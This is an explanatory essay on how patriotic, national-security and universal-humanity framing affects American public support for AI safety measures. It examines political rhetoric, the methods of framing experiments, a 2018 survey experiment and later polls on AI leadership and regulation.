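# How patriotic, national-security and universal-humanity framing affects public support for AI safety measures

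## What are the national, security and humanity frames, and how are their effects measured?

AI safety measures are rules meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). They include required testing of new systems, incident reports, shutdown requirements, pauses in development and international treaties. Public support for them may depend partly on how politicians, companies and campaigners talk about AI. Some describe it as a race against China, others as a great national project, a security threat or a danger to everyone.

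Political scientists call each of these descriptions a frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. A frame need not be false or manipulative. Countries do compete over AI, and AI could also harm people in all of them, but a speaker with two minutes has to choose what to emphasize. Researchers want to know whether that choice changes what the audience supports.

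### Four descriptions of AI

The national-competition frame presents AI as a race between countries, usually the United States and China, that one's own country must win. For example, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover, and its introduction says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The reason it gives is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

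The national-mission frame presents AI, or AI safety, as a shared national project like the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project. President Donald Trump used it on 24 November 2025 in an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order called for a "historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and told the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models on one platform. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared its scale to Apollo. The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science, not to make AI safer, so public reaction to it would be weak evidence of how people would respond to a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". A researcher who wants to test that idea has to write a new message.

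The national-security frame presents AI as a source of threats to the country, such as attacks by hostile states or terrorists. The competition frame also involves foreign adversaries, but its concern is that America will build AI too slowly, not that someone will misuse a powerful system. The White House's July 2025 Action Plan also uses the security frame. It promises to put the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models" (frontier models are the most capable AI systems of the day), to invest in biosecurity, and to stop malicious actors from stealing or misusing American technology.

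The universal-humanity frame presents AI as a danger or benefit shared by all people, whatever their country. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, used it on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, when he warned that AI could "escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, September 2026) states that his proposed bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) anywhere in the world.

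Real speeches and documents usually mix the frames. Trump's Genesis order opens with the race for technological dominance and then turns to the Manhattan Project. The Action Plan recalls the space race, which was both a national project and a contest with the Soviet Union. Sanders spoke of both the nation and humanity in one speech. Researchers write their own short, artificial messages mainly because they could not tell which frame had moved listeners if they measured reactions to these texts as a whole.

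### National language for and against regulation

Three of the four frames appeal to the nation, but their effects may differ. In American politics, both supporters and opponents of regulation use patriotic language.

The case against rules is the more familiar one. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The country is in a race with adversaries, Trump wrote, and "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Companies had been making the same argument for years. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website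 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The website claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in Transformer, which covers AI policy.

Sanders used national language for the opposite purpose, calling AI a "national emergency" in the December 2026 speech and asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The phrase had no legal force because, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can formally declare one. Gioino also noted that the Sanders bill had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. The phrase was a frame, meant to make people see AI as an urgent national issue. Sanders also used a security frame, citing recent outages in banking,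 air travel and a communications system at the National Security Agency, although the administration maintained that these were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

Other uses don't fit clearly on either side. In October 2022, officials under President Joe Biden put sweeping export controls on advanced chips because they were worried about the race with China. The controls were a heavy government intervention in the industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on race rhetoric, notes that Biden's farewell address in January 2025 both called for safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead. In the spring of 2026, Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation set the global standard, using the word "safety"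 itself in an argument about competition. Transformer reported the exchange as a sign of how the race story damages cooperation.

Participants in official debate do often seem to present patriotism and regulation as directly opposed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach concluded that the witnesses, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, cast alternative approaches to governing AI as "everything from infeasible to anti-American". This is one critical scholar's close reading of what senators heard, and it does not measure what the senators or the public came to believe.

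### How the race description spread

The best count of competition language comes from *Mainframes*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It marked every article that described AI as a contest, such as an "arms race", a "Sputnik moment" or a "battle for talent". It also sorted the uses by purpose: to motivate a change in policy, to explain the state of the world, or to criticise the competition frame itself.

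The number of articles with competition language grew over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most uses of the language were explanatory, though a growing share sought to motivate or criticize. In the United States, the people who most often used it to motivate came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

Transformer's account of the later history starts in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr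 Wang of the company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War".

CSET's 2015 peak probably comes before the Transformer article's 2017 starting date because CSET counted all kinds of rivalry, including between companies, while the article follows only the contest with China. Neither source measures what ordinary Americans have heard. The CSET count covers three outlets with a specialised readership and stops in 2019. The Transformer article argues a case, and it draws on a paper that its author was writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the race story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", but the Transformer article is not independent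 support for that claim.

There is less dispute that arms-race language is now widespread in Washington. In January 2026 the chairman of a House committee said the country "is in an AI arms race with China", a routine remark according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). That same month Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, said he worried that the words were losing their impact. A group backed by technology figures has also taken the message directly to the public, paying influencers to make videos that cast China as a technological threat, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

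Some people who work in or write about AI believe that invoking competition with China weakens support for regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI switch to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he brings up China. The journalist Shakeel Hashim has argued that experienced lobbyists would not keep talking about China if it did not work. Both remarks appear in *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece in the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. But Andreessen is an interested party telling an anecdote, Hashim is inferring from what lobbyists do, and both are talking about politicians. Testing whether the public reacts in the same way requires a different kind of evidence.

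### What counts as a framing effect

A framing effect is the change in people's answers that a frame causes. Suppose a woman in Ohio reads that America must beat China in AI, and then tells a pollster that she opposes a law requiring safety tests. The message may have persuaded her, or she might have opposed the law anyway. Its effect on her is the difference between the answer she gave and the answer she would have given at the same moment without reading it. Nobody can observe both answers, so each research design below either works around the missing one or addresses a different question that does not require it.

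Some experiments change only the wording of a message and keep the facts the same, which researchers call equivalence framing. For example, a pollster could tell half of a sample that a rule would let 90% of new AI models go on sale without delay, and tell the other half that it would delay 10% of them. If support differs between the halves by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference, which is a little irrational because both halves heard about the same rule.

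The other kind of framing, emphasis framing, adds a consideration to the message and usually a claim along with it. The four AI frames are of this kind. For example, "American companies would have to run these tests, and Chinese companies would not, so China would catch up" contains a prediction. A reader who had never thought about China now has a new argument to weigh, and may reasonably change her mind. The Action Plan's introduction also adds a claim, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. If a message built on that passage lowered support for regulation, it would be hard to tell how much of the effect came from the patriotic language and how much from the claim about standards.

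An experimenter can better isolate a frame's effect by keeping the claim the same and changing only who is at risk. One group reads that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon, endangering Americans. Another reads the same sentence ending in "endangering people everywhere". This tests national against universal appeals better than comparing two unrelated paragraphs does, but it is less realistic because campaigners don't write matched pairs of messages.

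### Random assignment to messages

Suppose a computer randomly assigns 1,000 people, each with an equal chance, to read either a short text saying that America must win the AI race or nothing. Everyone then says whether they support a law requiring safety tests. If 58% of those assigned the text say yes, compared with 64% of the others, the estimated effect of the message is 58 − 64, or −6 percentage points.

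Random assignment determined who read the text, so the two groups should be alike on average in party, age, opinion of China and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The answers of the group without a message therefore provide an estimate of how the readers would have answered if they hadn't seen it. This makes random assignment the strongest of the four designs for showing cause, and it is why the 2018 experiment that tested three messages about AI against one another is still of interest.

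Random assignment can still produce groups that differ by chance. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about plus or minus 6 points, so if the measured difference is 6 points, the true effect could be close to zero or as large as 12. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. A small experiment that finds "no effect" may therefore have been too small to detect one.

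A comparison group that reads nothing also helps show whether each text raises or lowers support. If the experimenter had compared the race text only with a text about humanity, a gap of 6 points could have meant that the race text lowered support, that the humanity text raised it, or both.

Even a large, well-run experiment measures the effect of one particular text on one set of people shortly after they read it. It does not show which sentence caused the effect, whether the effect lasts a month, or what happens when an opponent responds. Randomisation does not make the sample representative of the country. Congressman Moore's worry also applies here, because if most participants have already heard about the race with China many times, reading about it again may have little effect, even if the message had a large effect on them when it was new.

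### Asking the same people before and after

A cheaper approach is to ask the same people the same question before and after they see an argument. For example, if 140 of 200 people support the testing law at first, and 120 support it after seeing the argument that it would let China overtake America, support has fallen from 70% to 60%.

Surveying the same people before and after the message shows which of them changed their minds, which a single survey afterward can't do. The net loss of 20 might consist of 30 people who stopped supporting the law and 10 who started, and it may be worth finding out who those 10 are.

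The design lacks a group that heard no argument. Some people answer differently the second time only because they have thought more about the question or were never sure of their answer. Others can guess what the researcher wants, since the reason for repeating a question straight after an argument about China is fairly obvious, and they may answer accordingly. Others stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make the argument seem weaker than it is. A researcher can deal with part of the problem by asking a second, randomly chosen group the same question twice with an unrelated text in between. If support in that group falls by 4 points, then only about 6 of the original 10 points can be attributed to the argument.

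Without such a group, the result supports a modest claim: after hearing this argument, this many people gave a different answer.

### Forced choice

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated positions. For example:

- The government should require safety tests for AI, even if China gets ahead.
- The government should let American companies move fast to stay ahead of China, even if some systems are less safe.

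Polls on the trade-off between AI safety rules and keeping ahead of China make respondents choose between the two, so the answers show which one people put first. A simple "do you support" question can't show this, because nearly everyone likes safety when they don't have to give anything up for it.

The 62% figure does not show a framing effect, because everyone saw the same two sentences and we can't tell what the figure would have been without the mention of China. The question also assumes that tests would make America lose its lead, and respondents who disagree have no way to say so. Small differences in how the two options are worded matter a good deal. "Even if some systems are less safe" describes the downside mildly, and "even if AI causes a disaster" would probably lead more people to choose the tests.

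A pollster can test the effect of wording with an experiment that gives two versions of a question to random halves of a single sample. Comparing separate polls with different wording provides weaker evidence, because the polls usually also differ in date, sample and preceding questions.

Polls can also show that two attitudes are correlated, but not that one causes the other. For example, a poll might find that people who see China as a serious threat are less supportive of safety rules. Party affiliation could explain this if Republicans are both more worried about China and more wary of regulation in general. In that case, easing people's fears of China wouldn't change their support for the rules.

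### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Suppose the proposals are AI treaties that differ in whether China joins, who carries out inspections, and what the penalties are. A computer fills in each feature at random and shows the respondent two treaties side by side. The respondent picks one, then sees another pair.

If 500 people each judge four pairs of treaties, they see 4,000 treaties and choose 2,000. Suppose China joins half of the 4,000, and people choose 1,160 of the treaties with China and 840 of those without. A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals containing it that people choose, so it is 58% for treaties with China and 42% for treaties without. Fifty per cent is neutral, because people choose one treaty from every pair. The 16-point gap is the average effect of Chinese membership, and it is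 a causal estimate because a computer randomly chose which treaties included China.

The method works well for finding out which parts of a policy people care about, and it can test a dozen features with one sample. Respondents also find it harder to guess what the researcher is testing when the features all change at once.

A marginal mean of 58% for Chinese membership does not show that 58% of the public supports a treaty that includes China, because respondents had to pick one treaty from each pair, and even someone who dislikes all treaties contributed four choices. It also does not show that a majority prefers Chinese membership. A minority who always choose on that basis can outweigh a larger group who lean mildly the other way but usually decide on the penalties. The figure also depends on the treaties' other features. Chinese membership might matter a great deal when inspections are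 weak and hardly at all when they are strict, and the average would not show this difference.

Most conjoint experiments vary what a policy contains, while framing is about how someone describes it. These experiments can show that people prefer policies that include a treaty with China, but not whether a speech about the race with China would turn them against one. To test that, the researcher has to show a message to a randomly selected group before the choices begin, then compare that group's marginal means with those of people who did not read it.

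## What happened when the three frames were tested against one another?

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a report on American attitudes to the technology, describes the experiment that compared three messages about AI. Both researchers worked with the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults from 6 to 14 June 2018, and matched and weighted them to represent the US population. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

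### The messages

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. The United States and China, according to this opening, were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. Random assignment then put each person in one of four groups:

- The control group (510 people) read nothing more.
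- The pro-nationalist group (505) read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China, and to build military systems with American companies. The text ended with a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project and warned that China was on a path to getting there first.
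- The arms-race-risk group (493) read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not understand or could not control, and that the resulting accidents could involve nuclear weapons. Elon Musk then warned that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity group (492) read the same paragraph about accidents, word for word, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking in place of Musk's. Hawking warned that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization", but added that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

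The pro-nationalist message clearly uses the national-competition frame. The common-humanity message uses the universal-humanity frame much less clearly, because most of it is about a contest between two countries and only the quotation mentions civilization or the world. The arms-race-risk message doesn't fit any of the four frames well. It presents the race itself as the danger, while the national-security frame is about attacks by hostile states or terrorists. So the experiment did not test the national-security frame or the idea of making AI safety a national project.

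The control group is also less neutral than it sounds, because its members had just read about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore measures only what each message added to the effect of reading that. If the words "arms race" had already made people want more military spending, the pro-nationalist message would have had a smaller additional effect.

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should make a serious effort to cooperate with China to reduce the risks of such a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between American and Chinese labs and common safety standards.

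### The results

The averages below are calculated from the answers Zhang and Dafoe published for every group. A "don't know" counts as the average answer of the whole sample, as it did in the researchers' own analysis.

| Group | People | More military AI investment | More cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Pro-nationalist | 505 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Risks of an arms race | 493 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
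| One common humanity | 492 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

All eight averages are a little above zero, so people mildly favoured both policies whatever they had read. The arms-race-risk message lowered agreement with military investment, and Zhang and Dafoe found that the other messages had little effect. Readers of the pro-nationalist message were slightly less keen on military AI than the control group, although a gap of that size could easily be chance.

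People did not treat the two statements as opposites. The Center for the Governance of AI's web summary of the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, gives the correlation between the answers as only −0.05, where −1 would mean that the people who most favoured one policy most opposed the other. Knowing that someone wanted to outspend China on military AI told you almost nothing about whether they also wanted to cooperate with it. The correlation was strongest among people who had read the arms-race-risk message, but was still only −0.12, according to the Center's appendix. Some survey respondents tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which may have hidden a somewhat stronger opposition between the two policies. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that the public must choose between competing and cooperating.

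### What the "27%" means

Both the report and the web summary state that the arms-race-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This is the relative fall in the average score, which dropped from 0.61 to 0.45 (0.17 points before rounding) on a scale four points wide. It does not mean that agreement fell by 27 percentage points or that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

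The percentage also depends on where zero falls on the scale. Zhang and Dafoe gave "neither agree nor disagree" a score of 0. If they had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the average would have gone from 3.61 to 3.45, a fall of about 5% for the same change in opinion.

In the control group, 49% agreed with more military investment and 14% disagreed. Among readers of the arms-race-risk message, agreement was about 3 points lower, at 46%, and disagreement was about 6 points higher, at 20%. That is a modest effect for a short text, though a campaigner would probably be pleased with it.

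The estimate is also fairly uncertain. The report shows the estimated effects in a chart, so the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) has to be calculated from the published answers. It is about 0.07, ignoring the survey weights, which would probably make it slightly larger. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of about 0.30 to one of about 0.03, so the message may have had a substantial effect or hardly any.

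The arms-race-risk result also calls for caution because it is one of six comparisons with the control group (three messages, each tested on two statements). With six comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test by luck. The Bonferroni correction, which Zhang and Dafoe applied in other parts of the survey, accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.8% here. The arms-race-risk result has a p-value of about 1.6%, so it would not pass.

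### What the study could have missed

Researchers usually want an experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and for that the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Individual answers in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.08, and each group had about 500 people, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was

2.8 × √(1.08²/500 + 1.08²/500) ≈ 0.19 points.

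This is a change of about 9 percentage points in the share of people agreeing with a statement. The one effect Zhang and Dafoe found, 0.17, is smaller than that. If the true effect was 0.17, an experiment of this size would detect it only about two times in three. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates also tend to be too large, because estimates that chance made smaller don't reach significance.

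The common-humanity message had an estimated effect of almost zero on support for military investment, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.12. This rules out a large effect in either direction, but not an effect of 0.1, which could matter in a close political fight. For cooperation with China, the interval runs from −0.10 to +0.18, so the message could have raised support about as much as the arms-race-risk message lowered support for military spending.

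"No effect" is most misleading as a description of the pro-nationalist message. The message lowered support for cooperation by an estimated 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.23 to +0.04. The executive summary's claim that the message "failed to affect Americans' policy preferences" is stronger than these numbers support. The experiment did not detect an effect, but it could easily have missed one as large as the effect that made the headlines.

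The results differ slightly when the messages are compared with each other and not just with the control group. Readers of the pro-nationalist message scored 0.15 points lower on cooperation than readers of the arms-race-risk message, a gap about twice its standard error. This is weak evidence because it is one of several comparisons someone could make after seeing the data, but the gap is in the direction critics of race rhetoric would expect.

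The arms-race-risk and common-humanity messages shared the same paragraph about accidents, followed by a quotation from Musk in the first and from Hawking in the second. Readers who saw Musk's quotation scored 0.16 points lower on military investment than readers who saw Hawking's, again a gap of about two standard errors. If the gap is real, it must come from the quotations. The paragraph alone can't explain the effect of the arms-race-risk message, because the common-humanity group read it too and their scores didn't change. Perhaps the mention of a world war lowered support, or perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending reassured readers who had just become worried. Readers may also have simply reacted to Musk himself.

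### Speakers, policies and the passage of time

Each message had its own speaker, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the person delivering it. People trust an unnamed security official, a technology executive and a famous scientist to different degrees and on different subjects. Musk has since worked in the Trump administration, so his quotation might get a more partisan reaction now.

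Other experiments suggest that the speaker may matter less than one would think. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied whether Americans read about AI's environmental effects from a scientist or a journalist. This affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, whether people would prefer an AI-enabled fridge. In an experiment on the threat from China, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* found that Democrats' and Republicans' foreign policy views shifted in parallel regardless of the messenger, although an earlier study had suggested that the parties moved further apart when the warning came from Trump. These experiments don't show what happens when Hawking replaces Musk. A cleaner test would attribute all three messages to the same speaker, or to no one, as Toscano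 and Stone (2026) did in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* when they showed voters public figures' quotations without names.

A bigger problem is that the experiment did not ask about domestic AI safety measures. Both statements were about relations with China. The cooperation statement comes closest because it mentioned common safety standards, but it also mentioned joint research labs, and someone might like one and hate the other. Support for military investment may not indicate opposition to safety rules, either. A person could want more military AI and also want companies to test their chatbots before release. Support for the two policies in the experiment was almost uncorrelated (−0.05), although they looked like natural opposites.

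Public opinion may also have changed since 2018, when AI was a fairly remote subject for most people and about 13% of respondents answered "don't know" to each statement. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. It's unclear whether the 2018 effects would now be smaller or larger. People with firmer views may be harder to move with a short text, but those who have used a capable AI system may find a warning about uncontrollable military systems more believable.

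Beliefs about China may have changed as well, though the questions were different. In 2018, 46% of respondents who rated US AI research called it above average or best in the world, compared with 53% of those who rated China's. In a survey from June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked directly which country was more advanced in AI, and Americans named China over the United States by three to one, though many were unsure. Fewer people today would learn something new from the leaked memo's warning that China might get there first. Pew also found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, so an average effect across all voters could now hide different reactions in the two parties.

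### How the effects compare with those of other AI messages

Newer experiments have tested messages about AI that don't mention national rivalry. Their results show how much a short text can usually change people's views, and so whether the small effects found in 2018 were typical.

Brodeur and colleagues divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and groups that read texts presenting AI as either good or bad for the environment. The negative texts raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive texts lowered it by 4.2 points, but this change was not statistically significant. The 5.4-point increase is borderline. It was significant in a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, but would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-sided test.

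Longer and broader messages do not seem to shift support for regulation much more. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's dangers to jobs, health care, education and public safety. Others read a matching article about its benefits, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The article about dangers raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the article about benefits had no clear effect. The survey removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but did not filter the control group. The remaining article readers may therefore have been more attentive than the control group, which could have distorted the estimates.

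The last column of the table shows each change divided by the width of its scale. This is a crude way to compare experiments, because answers may be more spread out on one scale than on another.

| Message | What changed | Size of change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of an arms race (Zhang and Dafoe) | Support for military AI investment | −0.17 | 4.2% |
| AI harms the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 | 2.7% |
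| AI harms the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | Belief that AI will help the environment | −29.4 | 14.7% |
| AI helps the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | 7.7% |
| General dangers of AI (May 2024) | Support for federal regulation | +0.21 | 3.5% |
| General dangers of AI (May 2024) | Belief that AI will have good effects on daily life | −0.80 | 13.3% |

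The 2018 effect was ordinary in size by this measure. Messages with no national content changed support for regulation about as much as the arms-race warning changed support for military spending.

Apart from the subsidies, the larger effects were all on beliefs about AI itself. People readily accepted that AI was worse for the environment or daily life than they had thought, but most of that shift did not carry over into support for new rules. One reason may be that the control group already supported regulation fairly strongly. Another may be that people can believe AI is dangerous and still doubt the government will regulate it well.

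Support for the subsidies may have changed more because the message closely matched the policy. The positive texts described AI that saves energy in buildings, and the subsidies were for that kind of technology. A similar match may explain the 2018 result, where a warning about racing to deploy military AI changed views on military AI but had no clear effect on views about cooperation. If so, a message about a race with China might have little effect on support for safety testing unless it also claims that testing would slow America down.

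FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers many more messages. The institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments with a total of 7,867 Americans in 2022 and 2023. Some messages appealed to values such as fairness, rights and collective responsibility, and others explained how bias gets into AI systems. None presented AI as a contest between countries or a security threat. The effects the institute published in support of its recommendations were all changes in how well people understood AI, such as whether they knew that its results can be biased. They ranged from about 2% to 7% compared with a control group that read nothing. The institute also asked about policies such as independent audits, but it did not include effects on policy support among those results.

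Very short messages can have even less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) compared a sentence describing AI as social progress with one describing it as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the frightening one, compared with 58% among people who saw neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that their messages were too weak, and suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces or videos that explain how military investment could make cooperation with China less likely.

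### Newer tests of national messages

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2018 experiment or compared the same three messages since. More recent work covers parts of the question. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people, but it mainly compared messages about extinction with messages about nearer harms, such as risks to jobs and children. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a randomised experiment in which researchers reminded Chinese internet users of the technology contest with the United States. It measured willingness to share data, which is quite different from support for safety rules. There are also informal pilots, such as *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, which had 42 participants from a single online channel.

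A useful replication would have to be much larger than the original. It would need about 2,500 people in each of the same four groups, or 10,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the one Zhang and Dafoe found. It would also need a control group that had not read about an arms race beforehand.

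## Does the argument about losing to China weaken support for safety rules?

When Senator Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes him as an example of how American politicians use the race with China to argue for lighter rules at home.

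Suppose a voter supports mandatory safety tests for AI. Cruz can change her mind only if she wants America to lead, believes the tests would make it lose its lead, and thinks losing it would be worse than whatever the tests prevent. Pollsters have often asked people whether they want America to lead and whether they would put safety or speed first, but have rarely asked whether they believe safety rules would let China win.

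Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment testing whether hearing the argument about losing to China changes people's support for domestic safety rules. The evidence comes from polls, and in two of them the same people answered the same question twice.

### How much Americans want to lead

In the spring of 2025 the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave it at least a 6 and 37% gave it a 10. The figures were almost the same when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. RAND's researchers concluded that Americans appear to agree with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority.

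The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) suggests less public enthusiasm for leading in AI. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults a similar question, with answer choices in words, and 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

Americans' interest in winning the race may not have fallen at all between the two surveys. RAND's 72% includes people who gave a 6, one step above the middle of the scale, while Pew's 43% leaves out the 34% who called American leadership "somewhat" important. Including them would raise Pew's figure to 77%, and counting only scores of 9 and 10 would lower RAND's to about 44%. A score can't be converted exactly into a word like "very", but the two sets of answers are quite consistent. Someone who gives American leadership a 6 probably won't give up much for it, so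 the smaller figures are a better guide to how many people Cruz's argument could persuade.

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider American leadership extremely or very important, and the gap between old and young is wider. In Pew's survey, 56% of those aged 65 and over held this view, compared with 26% of those under 30.

People who warn about losing the lead also assume that their listeners think America has one. In Pew's survey only 12% said the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% said China was, 18% said they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Seven months earlier, in TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 48% of 1,978 registered voters said the United States was "leading the race" and 25% said China was. Morning Consult, which ran the poll for TechNet, a technology industry association, didn't offer "about equal" as an answer. That missing option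 and the restriction to registered voters probably don't fully explain why about twice as many people named the United States as China in this poll, while three times as many named China in Pew's. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys. If so, the effect on the argument is unclear, because a person who thinks China is already ahead might find the warning more urgent or might conclude that there is no lead left to protect.

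RAND also found that people who were more familiar with AI applications cared more about American leadership, after adjusting for sex, age and education, but were not more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND took this to mean that the worry reflects people's broader view of competition with China and has little to do with AI. If that is right, reassuring people about the technology won't make them less receptive to Cruz's argument.

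### A poll that asked twice

The best evidence that the argument can weaken support for rules comes from a poll for America's New Majority Project, a group linked to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) sets out the questions in this order:

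1. Do you prefer policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible", or policies that "put limits on its development"?
2. If the United States slows AI development, China and its Communist Party could take the lead. Which is the greater risk to the safety of the American people, rapid development at home or China becoming the leader?
3. How much do you trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI?
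4. "Now", do you prefer policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, or that put limits on it?

On the question about risk, 43% of respondents chose China and 36% chose rapid development at home. On the question about trust, 74% had no trust, 14% had some and 4% had a great deal. The table gives the answers to the repeated question.

| | Limits | As quickly as possible | Don't know | Lead for limits |
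|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the China questions | 66% | 19% | 15% | 47 points |
| After the China questions | 50% | 33% | 17% | 17 points |

The lead for limits shrank by 30 points. That is larger than the change in support for either side because a person who switches from limits to speed counts twice, as a loss for limits and a gain for speed. The lead would shrink by the same amount if 15% of the sample switched this way and no one else changed their answer.

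The sponsor described the gain in support for speed as 14% of Americans changing their opinion, but 14% is the net change, so more people may have changed their minds.

McLaughlin had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the fall the argument caused. Part of it may come from respondents who guessed what the pollster was after, or who felt that choosing limits again would contradict the answer they had just given about China. Careless answers are a less likely explanation, because they should shift in both directions and mostly cancel out. McLaughlin could have created a control group by splitting its sample. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 4 points, small enough to detect a shift of 16.

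Between the first question and the last, respondents were told that slowing down could put China in front and asked about the possibility that China might cheat on a treaty. Even a control group would not have shown how much each consideration affected their answers. The doubt about cheating matters because a treaty is the obvious way to have limits without falling behind, and the pollster raised it just before asking people to choose again. The poll also gave respondents no counterargument, such as the claim that tested products would sell better.

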